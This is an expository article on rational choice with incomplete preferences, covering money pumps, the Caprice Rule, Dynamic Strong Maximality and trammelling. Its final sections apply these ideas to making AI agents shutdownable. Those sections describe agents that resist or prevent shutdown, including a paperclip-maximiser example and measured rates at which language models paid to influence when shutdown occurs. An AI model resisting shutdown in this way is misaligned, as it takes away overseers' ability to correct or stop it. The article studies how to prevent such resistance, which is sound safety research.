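*Status quo maintenance* is the policy of keeping what one has unless offered something strictly better. In the Single-Souring Money Pump, an agent with this policy refuses B, so it never has the chance to take A−. In the single-sweetening case, it refuses B for the same reason and never has the chance to take A+. A stubborn agent on the outcome reading might miss this gain, but an agent that maintains the status quo always misses it.

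John Wentworth suggested a policy of this kind in *Why Subagents?*, which preceded *Why Not Subagents?*. He pictured an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee whose members each have a utility function and can veto a trade. The careers agent would be a committee of two, one member for each weighting. The member that weights money more vetoes the swap from A to B, because its score would fall from 6.0 to 4.0. The member that weights love more would veto the swap from B to A+, because its score would fall from 6.0 to 4.4. Yet both members prefer A+ to A.

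*Why Not Subagents?* illustrates the problem with pizza toppings. Someone prefers pepperoni to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. This lack of preference cannot be indifference, because mushroom and pepperoni would then both have the same utility as anchovy, and so as each other. If this person has mushroom and refuses to trade it for anchovy, they finish with mushroom, even though they could have traded the anchovy for pepperoni, which they prefer. Thornley had raised the same objection to Wentworth's original policy. Wentworth and Lorell concluded that the committee would do better to make a deal in advance, which raises the question of whether the agent's preferences would still be incomplete afterwards.

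Status quo maintenance does better in simple settings. If offers come one at a time and the careers agent can refuse each of them, it swaps only for a career it strictly prefers to its current one. If its preferences are transitive, it therefore prefers each new career to all those it held before, and it needs neither memory nor foresight to achieve this. The policy even protects the agent when a recruiter makes an offer after a coin toss, because the agent keeps whichever career the coin gave it. The outcome reading of stubbornness fails in that case.

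The policy gives less protection when it is unclear what the status quo is. Suppose the agent's employer will move it from A to B unless it objects, and then from B to A− unless it objects again. If the agent treats whatever happens by default as the status quo, it allows both moves and ends up with A−. Stubbornness prevents this loss because it applies whenever the agent could have kept A, no matter who proposed the change. If the agent has no career yet and has to choose between the two agencies, it has no status quo to keep, so the status quo policy does not stop it from going north and taking A−.

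An agent can also miss a gain by making decisions separately. Suppose it is in C, at (5, 5), and can change its duties in two ways. One change lowers love by 2 points and raises money by 2.5, and the other lowers money by 2 and raises love by 2.5. Either change alone would score 4.8 under one weighting and 5.7 under the other, compared with 5 under both for staying in C, so the agent has a gap between each change and staying. Considering the changes one at a time, it refuses both. Together they would have taken it to (5.5, 5.5), which is better under both weightings.

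#### The endowment effect and sunk costs

Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, reviews the evidence that people often hold on to what they have, and criticises the usual explanation that their preferences change with their possessions. On that explanation, the same person with different possessions is in effect several different agents, so there is no single ranking to judge whether a decision made the person better or worse off. Mandler instead keeps the preferences fixed but lets them be incomplete. An agent can then refuse B while in A, and refuse A while in B, without its preferences changing. It still prefers A to A− wherever it starts, so a move from A to A− is a loss by its own standards.

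Fixed preferences with gaps can also produce the *endowment effect*, in which people demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Suppose the careers agent maintains the status quo. If it is in B, it will leave for a loveless career only if that career's money score is above 15. If it is in a loveless career, it will leave for B only if that career's money score is below 6⅔. Its selling price for B is therefore more than twice its buying price, although its preferences are the same in both cases.

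*Choices without preferences* (2025), published in *Psychological Review*, applies this idea to several supposed anomalies in human choice. It argues that completeness is neither a compelling norm nor psychologically plausible, and it analyses the endowment effect, status quo maintenance and the sunk cost effect as decisions that a rational agent with incomplete preferences might make. The *sunk cost effect* is the tendency to continue with something because one has already paid for it. Suppose the careers agent pays a fee worth one point of money to move from A to B, and can then return to A without a refund. Returning would leave it with A−. The agent has a gap between B and A−, so staying in B goes against no preference, and it is the only way to avoid having paid for nothing. The agent does stay because of the fee, but it does no worse by its own standards.

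The article also covers *coherent arbitrariness*, the finding that people's first valuation of something can be arbitrary while their later valuations are consistent with it. A stubborn agent would show this pattern. Its preferences do not settle whether to give up a loveless career at (0, 12) for B, so its first choice could go either way. If it takes B, it can no longer leave B for a loveless career at (0, 11), because it has already turned down the better one at (0, 12). It then has to value B as if B were worth at least twelve points of money.

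These explanations show that such behaviour need not be irrational, but they don't show that incomplete preferences cause it. One test would be to offer people a slightly better version of what they have. An agent that keeps A only because of a gap in its preferences would swap it for A+ at once. If people are also reluctant to make that swap, something other than incompleteness must be holding them back.

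### The Caprice Rule

Thornley's Caprice Rule tells the agent to consider where whole sequences of trades lead. He proposed it in reply to the pizza example. Its model, in Weatherson's *Decision making with imprecise probabilities* (2008), is a rule for agents with several probability functions, whereas Thornley's is for agents with several utility functions. Under Thornley's rule, the agent may not make a sequence of trades that ends with X if another available sequence ends with some Y such that:

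- each of its utility functions ranks Y at least as high as X, and
- at least one of them ranks Y higher than X.

The agent chooses arbitrarily among the sequences that remain.

Thornley points out that this rule implies two simpler policies. The backward-looking policy is the version of stubbornness that restricts what the agent settles on. Under the forward-looking policy, the agent will not settle on anything it strictly disprefers to an option it could settle on later. In the Single-Souring Money Pump, the backward-looking policy forbids A− because the agent could have kept A. In the single-sweetening case, the forward-looking policy forbids A because the agent could go on to get A+.

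The Caprice Rule gives almost the same verdicts as the plan reading of stubbornness in trees without chance events, but they can differ when two options tie under one weighting. An unpaid career at (8⅓, 0) ties with C at 5.0 when love counts for more, but scores 3⅓ to C's 5.0 when money counts for more. The tie leaves the careers agent with a gap between the two, so stubbornness allows either career, while the Caprice Rule forbids the unpaid one if C is available.

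The rule requires the agent to give up A for B even though it does not prefer B to A, and the agent may then keep B. An agent that already knows it will never take A+ could object that its real choice is between A and B, and that an option it intends to ignore should not force it out of A. But only its own later choice would prevent it from getting A+. If intending to pass up A+ were enough to excuse keeping A, intending to take A− could equally excuse ending the souring pump with A−.

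#### Offers that may not come

Looking ahead requires knowing what is ahead. An agent that is unsure can use Thornley's method of treating a swap as a lottery over what might follow. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the recruiter will offer A+ after the swap, and the agent would accept it with probability *p*. Swapping then gives it A+ with probability 0.5*p* and B otherwise, which scores:

- 6.0 − 0.8*p* when love counts for more
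- 4.0 + 1.3*p* when money counts for more

Even if the agent is sure to accept A+, these scores are 5.2 and 5.3. A scores 4.0 and 6.0, so there is still a gap and the agent may keep A. If it then learns that A+ was coming, it has missed a gain, but it did not choose anything worse than it expected from swapping. The agent strictly prefers the swap only if it would take A+ when offered and the chance of the offer is above 10/13 (about 77%).

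Thornley says the agent can use this method in trees of any size by predicting its later choices and using the predictions to value its earlier ones. The method works only if there is an earlier choice to improve. When the recruiter makes an offer after a coin toss, the agent has no choice to make before the toss, so it may still swap either way unless it compares plans that cover both results.

A rule based on prediction is also riskier than one based on memory, because an agent that remembers refusing A knows that A was available, but its expectation of A+ may be wrong. In the single-sweetening case the mistake does little harm, since the agent would be left with B, which is not worse than A. But suppose the agent must either take A now or resign and wait for A+, and will be unemployed if A+ never comes. If it is wrongly certain that A+ is coming, the forward-looking policy requires it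 to refuse A, and it ends up with (0, 0).

### Strong Maximality

Petersen's Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM) builds on a rule for single choices. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, compares three ways of choosing from a set of options:

- **Optimality**: choose X only if X is at least as preferred as every other option.
- **Maximality**: choose X only if no option is strictly preferred to X.
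- **Strong Maximality**: choose X only if no option is strictly preferred to X, or to anything that a chain of indifferences within the set connects to X.

Optimality is too strict for an agent with gaps in its preferences. The careers agent does not regard either A or B as at least as good as the other, so optimality would not allow it to choose either one. Maximality allows both, and if A− is also available, it rules out only A−.

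Bradley thinks Maximality is sometimes too lenient and gives the example of a teacher who ranks three students by ranges of marks. The teacher treats two students as comparable in a subject if their ranges overlap there.

| Student | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher ranks Ann above Bob, because Ann is clearly better at maths and their English marks overlap. Bob and Carol rank equally, because each is clearly better in one subject. Ann's and Carol's marks overlap in both subjects, and the teacher does not rank them against each other. If the teacher had to pick the best student, Maximality would allow Ann or Carol. Strong Maximality would allow only Ann, because Carol ranks equally with Bob, who ranks below Ann. Bradley's reason for Strong Maximality is that someone indifferent between two options should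 find both acceptable to choose, or neither.

An agent can apply Strong Maximality by elimination. It first removes every option that is worse than another, then every option it regards as equal to one it has removed, and repeats the second step until it finds no more options to remove.

The example depends on treating Bob and Carol as equal, which is doubtful. The careers agent also compares options that are each better in one respect, and treats most such pairs as having a gap between them. If the teacher did the same, Strong Maximality would allow Carol as well. Bradley proves that the two rules coincide whenever preferences are transitive, so the difference never affects the careers agent.

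The extra strictness is useful for agents whose preferences are not transitive. Bradley proves that, for finite sets, Strong Maximality always leaves something to choose if and only if the agent's preferences are *Suzumura consistent*: whenever each option in a series is at least as preferred as the next, the last is not strictly preferred to the first. The teacher's ranking meets this condition although it is not transitive.

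Neither kind of maximality satisfies *Set Expansion*, the condition that if two options are both acceptable in a small set, and one is still acceptable when more options are added, then so is the other. The single-sweetening case shows why an agent with gaps should violate it. The careers agent may choose either A or B when they are the only options, but once A+ is added, B is still acceptable and A is not. An agent that compares only A and B at the first choice therefore judges A acceptable, while one that compares everything it could reach does not. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* cites the failure of Set Expansion to explain why backward induction alone does not prevent such agents from suffering avoidable losses, even when they consider every way of breaking their ties.

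### Dynamic Strong Maximality

Petersen applies Strong Maximality to plans and adds a condition about the past. Let *S*(*n*) be the set of plans that are strongly maximal among those available at choice point *n*. A plan *p* is permissible at *n* if and only if:

(a) *p* is in *S*(*n*), and

(b) no other plan in *S*(*n*) was more choiceworthy than *p* at an earlier choice point.

In the single-sweetening case, only condition (a) constrains the agent's choice. At the start, the agent's plans lead to A, B and A+. A is worse than A+, so the agent must choose a plan that leads to B or A+, and may end with either.

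The agent needs condition (b) to avoid the Single-Souring Money Pump. After the first swap, it can reach only B and A−, and both are strongly maximal because of the preferential gap between them. At the start, when the agent could still keep A, it would have ruled out A− but not B. B was the more choiceworthy plan then, so condition (b) requires the agent to keep B now. Condition (b) only decides between plans that the agent's present preferences allow, so it never makes the agent act against a preference.

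Petersen calls an agent *unexploitable* if no forcing money pump works on it, and *opportunistic* if it also never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences allow it. An agent with both properties is *invulnerable*. Every opportunistic agent is unexploitable, so invulnerability is the same as opportunism. This is a higher standard than the one Gustafsson uses. Wentworth and Lorell had argued that incomplete preferences lead to dominated strategies, and Petersen sets out to show that the cause is the agent's choice rule, not the gaps in its preferences.

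An agent that has Suzumura-consistent preferences and follows DSM neither pays for what it already had nor misses a gain it could foresee, provided the decision tree is known and has no chance events. Petersen's further paper on the subject, *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom*, is forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*.

#### The theorem for uncertain trees

Petersen extends the result to trees with chance events. The theorem for an agent that makes a new plan at each choice point is that a plan is permissible later exactly when it was permissible earlier, as long as chance has not ruled it out. It assumes that:

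- The agent values a plan at a chance event by averaging over what the plan does after each possible result.
- Its preferences between plans do not change as it moves through the tree.
- The probability of each result does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.

Splicing plans together shows why these assumptions matter. Let *V*<sub>w</sub>(*p*) be the value of plan *p* under weighting *w*. At a chance event where result *i* has probability *P*(*i*), and *p*<sub>i</sub> is the part of the plan that follows *i*, the first assumption gives:

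*V*<sub>w</sub>(*p*) = Σ *P*(*i*)*V*<sub>w</sub>(*p*<sub>i</sub>)

1. Suppose the agent accepts *p* at the start, but after result *i* it finds some continuation *q*<sub>i</sub> that beats *p*<sub>i</sub> under every weighting.
2. It could have planned from the start to do *q*<sub>i</sub> after *i* and follow *p* after every other result.
3. This spliced plan is better than *p* by *P*(*i*)[*V*<sub>w</sub>(*q*<sub>i</sub>) − *V*<sub>w</sub>(*p*<sub>i</sub>)], which is positive under every weighting if *i* has any chance of happening.
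4. The agent would therefore have preferred the spliced plan at the start and would not have accepted *p*.

So chance events alone never give the agent a reason to abandon a plan it rightly accepted. Condition (b) stops the agent from later adopting a plan it would have rejected at the start.

Step 3 fails if changing the plan also changes the probabilities. For instance, the traveller stranded in the desert would never have reached town if they had planned not to pay. Petersen's own example is a version of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor's behaviour depends on what the agent will do. Agents with complete preferences have the same trouble if they keep making new plans.

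Petersen therefore proves a second version for agents that combine DSM with backward induction. These agents predict their later choices and consider only plans they would carry out, so the theorem no longer needs the third assumption, but its guarantee covers only those plans. A traveller of this kind predicts that they would not pay and so stays in the desert, while a resolute traveller gets to town. Petersen notes that resolute agents are the easiest to protect, because by definition they never follow a plan that looked worse than another at the start.

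The averaging in the first assumption is also open to dispute. Anyone who accepts Negative Dominance will not always rank plans by their averages.

The agent must also keep to one plan when a chance event comes before the offers. If the offers follow a coin toss, DSM permits the same plans as the plan reading of stubbornness. An agent that chose a new plan after the toss could therefore swap whichever way the coin landed, even though each plan it adopted was permissible at the start. To avoid this, its choices after heads and after tails must belong to the same permissible plan.

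The table compares the rules for an agent with the careers agent's preferences. The agent knows the tree in advance and has no career when it chooses between the two agencies. "Misses" means that the agent may end up with the worse result, and "always" marks the cases where it must.

| Rule | Single-souring pump | Single-sweetening case | Two agencies | Offers after a coin toss | What the agent has to keep track of |
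|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stubbornness, outcome reading | Blocks the loss | Misses the gain | Misses | Misses | Options it has refused |
| Stubbornness, plan reading | Blocks the loss | Secures A+ or B | Blocks | Blocks, if it sticks to one plan | All plans, past and present |
| Status quo maintenance | Blocks the loss | Always misses the gain | Misses | Blocks | What it holds now |
| Caprice Rule | Blocks the loss | Secures A+ or B | Blocks | Misses, unless it compares whole plans | Past options and future offers |
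| DSM | Blocks the loss | Secures A+ or B | Blocks | Blocks, if it sticks to one plan | All plans, past and present |

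## Whether following the rule amounts to completing one's preferences

An agent that has given up A, the lucrative career at (0, 10), for B, the unpaid one at (10, 0), must refuse A− from then on. Someone who watched only its later choices would see it always keep B over A−, just as if it preferred B. A commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* objected that an agent following Thornley's Caprice Rule in effect adds a new preference whenever it settles a choice that its preferences leave open. On this view, the agent gradually completes its preferences, and the rule only nominally keeps them incomplete.

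Following the rule can narrow a gap considerably. The careers agent starts with a gap between B and any loveless career with a money score between 6⅔ and 15. Giving up A closes the part of that range below 10. If the agent then stays in B and turns down unexpected offers at (0, 12) and (0, 14), only scores from 14 to 15 remain open, and it acts almost as if it valued B at an exact money score.

Thornley largely accepted the objection. He answered that the agent's preferences would become complete only after it had faced a wide enough range of options, which might take a very long time or never happen. But he conceded more than he had to. Under the rule, an agent that chooses B over A may still go back to A, so the choice doesn't become a preference for B.

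Later in the discussion, Thornley gave an example that uses this freedom. An agent trades A for B, trades B back for A, and then declines to trade A for B+, a slightly better version of B. The rule permits all three choices. An agent with complete preferences that treated each offer as the last would make the first trade only if it liked B at least as much as A, and the second only if it liked A at least as much as B. If it made both trades, it would be indifferent between A and B, so it would prefer B+ to A and accept the final offer.

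### One decision tree or many

The commenter replied that an agent with complete preferences could have made the same choices if it had known every offer in advance. It might have liked A best all along and reached it by a roundabout route. This is correct, and it applies to any agent that ends with something no worse than anything else it could have had, because some utility function ranks that outcome at the top. A single run through a decision tree known in advance therefore can't prove that the agent has a gap in its preferences.

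The utility function need not trade love for money at a fixed rate. Suppose the careers agent can choose A, B or a third option, D, at (4.9, 4.9). The rule permits D because there is a gap between D and each of the others. But if love has weight *w* and money 1 − *w*, A scores 10(1 − *w*), B scores 10*w* and D scores 4.9. Either A or B always scores at least 5, so D never scores highest. D can score highest only if the utility function includes a bonus for balance between love and money.

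If the agent can also toss a coin between A and B, the plan reading rules out D, because the toss averages (5, 5). If the agent can use coins of any bias, a standard result about convex sets implies that every plan the rule permits is best, or tied for best, under some weight for love between 0.4 and 0.6. So within one known tree, a careers agent that follows the plan reading does what some utility maximiser could have done.

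The difference appears when the agent faces separate trees. Suppose many copies of the agent each make one choice, having turned nothing down before.

| Choice | What the copies do | What a single utility function would require |
|---|---|---|
| A or A− | All take A | *u*(A) > *u*(A−) |
| A or B | Some take each | *u*(A) = *u*(B) |
| A− or B | Some take each | *u*(A−) = *u*(B) |

No function meets all three requirements. Thornley (2025) uses a behavioural test of this kind in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*. On this test, an agent prefers one option to another if it reliably chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them stochastically. Sweetening one option, or improving it slightly, then shows whether the lack of preference is a gap or indifference.

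A researcher who looked only at the choice between A and B would see an apparent tie. *Utility Engineering* (2025), which computes utilities from language models' choices, calls preferences coherent if they are complete and transitive, on the grounds that they then lack internal contradiction. The preferences of the copies in the table also lack internal contradiction, but no utility function fits them.

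### A contract about pizza

*Why Not Subagents?* presents a different challenge, which is that an agent with gaps has a reason to get rid of them. Wentworth and Lorell imagine that John and David must share a pizza and give its toppings these utilities:

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David swap their pizza for another only if both prefer the new one. John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. They could sign a contract in which each gives up his veto on these swaps. Together they would then have a complete ranking of the toppings, from best to worst: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

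Such a contract can hurt one of them if some offers are more common than others. Suppose they are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy and receive at most one offer. If they have anchovy, someone always offers pepperoni, but if they have mushroom, someone offers anchovy only a quarter of the time.

| Contract | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | John's average | David's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
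| None | 50% | 50% | 0% | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 37.5% | 12.5% | 50% | 2.375 | 1.75 |
| John gives up his veto, and David gives up his with probability ¼ | 37.5% | 50% | 12.5% | 1.625 | 2.125 |

David would refuse the second arrangement but accept the third. Wentworth and Lorell choose the probabilities so that anchovy remains exactly as likely as before. The only effect is then to turn some mushroom pizzas into pepperoni, a change both men want.

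Their general argument concerns *strongly incomplete* preferences, in which an agent prefers one option to another but has no preference between either of them and some third option. It has three steps:

1. If preferences are strongly incomplete, the agent can add preferences at random, as John and David did, and make a better outcome more likely at the expense of a worse one.
2. If preferences are incomplete but not strongly so, the agent can group together the options between which it has no preference. Every option in one group then beats every option in the next, so numbering the groups gives a utility function.
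3. An agent with strongly incomplete preferences can therefore keep improving its position until a utility function describes what it does.

Wentworth and Lorell present this as a sketch and note several weaknesses. It works only if John and David expect the same offers and their bargaining doesn't break down. John and David also ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they sign the contract. The utility function in step 2 ranks only outcomes that are certain, so reaching *expected* utility would take further axioms. And if the swap from anchovy to pepperoni could never happen, the committee would be indifferent to completing its preferences.

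### What the contract adds to the Caprice Rule

Thornley replied that the argument works against the veto rule, but not against incomplete preferences in general. Under the Caprice Rule, an agent that foresees the swaps from mushroom to anchovy to pepperoni never stays with mushroom, so a contract could not improve its result. Another commenter designed a money pump that charged the agent a fee to complete its preferences, but withdrew it after realising this.

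Uncertainty about later offers weakens the reply less than one might expect. If swapping A for B has only an even chance of leading to an offer of A+, Thornley's method treats the swap as a lottery, and the careers agent has a preferential gap between swapping and keeping A. Keeping A is then not a dominated strategy.

His opponent suggested judging strategies by what they yield in each possible state. If the agent swaps and always accepts A+ when offered, it gets something better than A if the offer comes, and B, which is no worse than A, if it does not. On this view keeping A is dominated after all. But Thornley pointed out that the principle behind this judgement leads in a circle:

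| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| B for certain | B | B |
| First gamble | B− | A+ |
| A for certain | A | A |
| Second gamble | A− | B+ |

Each option is better than the next if the coin lands one way, and there is a gap between the two if it lands the other way. The same is true of the second gamble compared with B for certain. Anyone who accepts the principle must prefer every option in the table to the one below it, and the last option to the first.

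Wentworth and Lorell can still appeal to a designer who plans ahead for a short-sighted agent, or to a process with the same effect, such as evolution or AI training. Thornley answered that completing the agent's preferences need not help even then. Suppose the agent will choose between A and B without knowing what comes next. B has an even chance of leading to A+, and A has an even chance of leading to B+. If the agent takes A with probability *p*, the probability that it misses a gain is ½*p* + ½(1 − *p*), which is ½ whatever *p* is.

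If the chances were 60% and 40% instead, always taking B would reduce the probability of a missed gain to 40%. A designer could therefore have a reason to complete the agent's preferences, but only when some offers are more likely than others. Thornley conceded that training might make completion hard to avoid. That difficulty would come from how people build such agents, though, and would not show that an agent with incomplete preferences must lose by its own standards.

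### An agent that draws an exchange rate at random

Perhaps a stubborn agent is a utility maximiser that draws a new utility function before each game. Suppose it tosses a coin to decide whether love or money will count for more, then keeps that weighting throughout the game. Over many games, it chooses A over B about half the time, and A− over B about half the time. It always chooses A over A−, and it never ends with A− when it could have had A. It would pass the earlier test for a gap, even though it maximises a utility function in every game.

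This view accurately describes only some stubborn agents. An agent that draws one of the two weightings never picks D when A and B are also available, but a stubborn agent that cannot randomise may pick it.

How often an agent makes each choice could also provide evidence. If an agent drew the weight for love uniformly at random from the range 0.4 to 0.6, it would take A over B half the time but A+ over B about 62% of the time, because A+ wins whenever love's weight is below 11/21. A stubborn agent could toss a fair coin in both cases, but the rule doesn't fix the odds, so it might also show the same shift.

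A better test is whether the agent gives something up to change the odds. Suppose a fair coin will decide whether it gets A or B, but it can raise the probability of either one to 90%. Doing so means losing a point of money if it gets A, or a point of love if it gets B.

| Option | Score with love 0.6 | Score with love 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the coin alone | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Pay to make A more likely | 3.78 | 5.22 |
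| Pay to make B more likely | 5.22 | 3.78 |

An agent that draws one of these weightings always pays, because each weighting favours one of the bribes. The careers agent has a gap between every pair of options in the table, so it may leave the coin alone every time, but stubbornness also allows it to pay. Gaps and stubbornness together therefore don't guarantee that an agent will refuse to pay.

### Trammelling

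Petersen examined whether his rule, DSM, makes an agent behave over time as if its preferences had become complete. He calls this *trammelling* and defines it as a shrinking of the set of permissible options through repeated choice.

Petersen and Eric Chen argued that trammelling can't happen if the agent knows the structure of its tree, including any chance events. Such an agent chooses among complete plans from the start. In the Single-Souring Money Pump, only the plans that end with A or B are permissible at the outset, so refusing A− later removes nothing from the set of permissible plans. Petersen compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule placed between hay and water. Once the mule starts walking, an observer can predict which it will reach, but this doesn't show that the mule preferred that one before it set off. He presents this part as a conceptual argument, not a theorem.

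His theorems concern agents that reach what they thought was the end of the tree and find further choices there. They cover trees without chance events:

- **If no new outcomes appear**, trammelling does not occur. The choice between two outcomes stays open if it was open before and both are still available.
- **If new outcomes appear**, trammelling can occur. An agent that took B over A and then unexpectedly receives an offer of A− has to keep B, although it has a gap between B and A−.
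- **If preferences are transitive**, the choice among a set of outcomes always stays open when there is a gap between each pair and no outcome the agent can rank is better than any of them.

Petersen also finds a limit to trammelling when preferences divide outcomes into classes, so that each outcome is comparable to all the others in its class and to none outside it. The agent can then still choose among at least as many outcomes as there are classes. In his example, each outcome is a pair (*s*, *c*), and the agent compares two outcomes only if they have the same *s*, preferring the one with the higher *c*. The best outcome for each *s* always remains permissible.

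The careers agent's preferences don't divide in this way, because it can compare A with A−−, and A−− with C, but not A with C. This limit therefore doesn't apply to it, which is consistent with how its options narrowed as it kept refusing loveless careers.

Wentworth objected that Petersen had only moved all the trammelling to the first moment. In his view, the agent somehow picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if it had complete preferences that favour that plan. Trammelling can still have occurred, he argued, even if no one knew beforehand which plan the agent would pick. Petersen replied that an agent that picks B from A, A+ and B might pick A+ if it faced the same choice again, so one cannot infer that it prefers B.

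Petersen's reply shows that the agent keeps the gaps in its preferences when it compares whole plans. Wentworth, however, was interested in what the agent does after it chooses a plan, because he had in mind an AI system that people may want to switch off. If such a system settled on a plan in which nobody presses its shutdown button, it might stop its operators from pressing it. Petersen agreed that having several permissible plans is not enough to prevent this. Their exchange narrowed the question to whether such an agent would turn down chances to influence the button that required some sacrifice.

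Another commenter used the single-sweetening case to show that the rule can make an agent cross a preferential gap. Let A and A+ be outcomes in which the button stays unpressed, and let B be an outcome in which somebody presses it. If the agent can reach A+ only through B, DSM forbids it to stay with A. Petersen answered that both A+ and B remain permissible at the end. That is true, but the agent must still make the first move, which changes the state of the button.

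### Preferential gaps and shutdown

The dispute matters to these writers because of its implications for advanced AI. According to *coherence arguments*, capable artificial agents will come to maximise expected utility, because otherwise they would pursue dominated strategies. Thornley argues against this in *There are no coherence theorems*. If coherence arguments fail, designers could build a capable agent with lasting preferential gaps, which might help the designers switch it off.

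Thornley proved that, under certain conditions, an agent will reliably prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed, and will reliably cause the button to be pressed if it has the opposite preference. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* that this theorem and others like it assume complete preferences. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley therefore proposed giving agents incomplete preferences.

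His current version of the proposal, revised in July 2026, calls for *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories* (POST). A trajectory is a possible course of events up to the agent's shutdown. The agent has preferences between many trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. These preferences divide into separate classes, one for each length, as Petersen's limit on trammelling requires.

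Thornley illustrates the idea with an agent that cares only about making paperclips. It can allow shutdown or spend resources resisting it:

| | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if early | Chance of late shutdown | Paperclips if late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 90% | 1 | 10% | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 10% | 0 | 90% | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the expected number of paperclips resists shutdown, even though allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip whatever length the trajectory turns out to have. Resisting sacrifices that paperclip only to make a longer trajectory more likely. Thornley wants the agent to satisfy *Neutrality*, which means that it never makes such sacrifices. If it also never chooses an option when it prefers another, it will not resist shutdown where resisting requires such a sacrifice, which he thinks is the case in almost every situation.

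The random-draw view matters because an agent that randomly drew a complete ranking favouring longer trajectories would resist being switched off whenever the gain in length outweighed the lost paperclip. An agent that chooses different lengths on different occasions is therefore not necessarily safe to switch off.

Thornley derives Neutrality from POST using further principles, which he expects competent agents to satisfy. One is Negative Dominance, which the careers agent violates by preferring an even chance of A or B to D. Another is that an agent with no preference between two results should not pay to make one more likely. He compares this to being offered a free ice cream and either choosing the flavour or spinning a wheel to decide it. Someone who is happy to spin shouldn't then bribe the seller to bias the wheel.

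The careers agent's preferences violate this principle too. The agent may pay to make A more likely, because the bribe scores 5.22 against 5.0 on the weighting that favours money. That doesn't look incompetent, so designers might have to train agents to follow the principle instead of assuming that competent agents will. Thornley argues that training would encourage this anyway, because users don't want agents to spend resources on differences that don't matter to them.

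Thornley has also worried that an agent might not mind losing its gaps. If it came to prefer A to B, it would choose A over B, and it doesn't disprefer that choice now. This is a problem for the careers agent, which could settle on any exchange rate within its range without making a choice it now objects to. But an agent that satisfies Neutrality has a reason not to change. If it came to prefer longer trajectories, it might resist shutdown in the paperclip case, where it now strictly prefers to allow it. Thornley mentions an argument by Tim L. Williamson that agents often have reasons of this kind.

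*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) instead treats shutdown as a game in which a machine can block or cause its own shutdown. It requires the machine's preferences about shutdown to be independent of its other preferences.

### Training agents to have gaps

Thornley et al. (2025), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, trained simple agents to collect coins in a small grid, and Cullen and colleagues extended the method to neural networks and language models. Each grid contains a button that delays shutdown. The agent plays the same grid many times without remembering its earlier runs. On run *i*, the reward for a coin worth *c* is:

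λ<sup>*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*</sup> × *c*/*m*

Here *a* is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the same length, *k* is the number of lengths available, and *m* is the most it could collect in a run of that length. λ is a number between 0 and 1, which Cullen and colleagues set at 0.9 for the neural networks. Suppose there are two lengths and the agent chose the longer one in its first two runs. On the third run, the formula multiplies the reward by 0.9 if the agent chooses the longer length again and by about 1.11 if it chooses the shorter one. Because the agent can't remember its earlier choices, its best policy is to pick each length half the time and collect as much as it can in either case.

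The researchers measured how evenly the agents chose between lengths (*neutrality*) and what share of the coins available at the chosen length they collected (*usefulness*). On grids not used in training, the two kinds of neural network the researchers trained scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality and 0.74 and 0.75 for usefulness. A language model that chose from written descriptions scored 0.96 and 1.0. The neural networks were 11% and 18% more useful than similar agents trained with an ordinary reward.

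Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this measure of usefulness hides a large loss. An agent that picks each length half the time does so even if the longer run offers far more coins, so adding coins to the longer run can make the loss as large as one likes. Thorstad also doubts that the standard arguments show that the shutdown problem is hard enough to justify this loss.

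Part of Thornley's answer is that agents in the wider world will not choose between fixed lengths, because every action leaves some chance of each length. Under further conditions, he shows that they will add up the utility they expect at each length and ignore how likely each length is. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 now, or invest and earn $3 later if nobody shuts it down first. Taking the money scores 1 + 1 = 2, and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. But it won't give up anything to keep running, even when running longer would do a great deal of good. This drawback is hard to remove, because the same disposition keeps the agent from resisting shutdown.

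In a revised version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen and colleagues trained two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested whether they would pay to influence when shutdown occurs. Qwen's average probability of paying fell from 0.62 before training to 0.30 afterwards, and Llama's fell from 0.42 to 0.23. Paying was the most likely choice on more than half of the prompts for each model before training, and on 1% or fewer afterwards. The training carried over to a kind of choice the models had not practised, but neither model fully satisfied Neutrality, because an agent that did would never pay.
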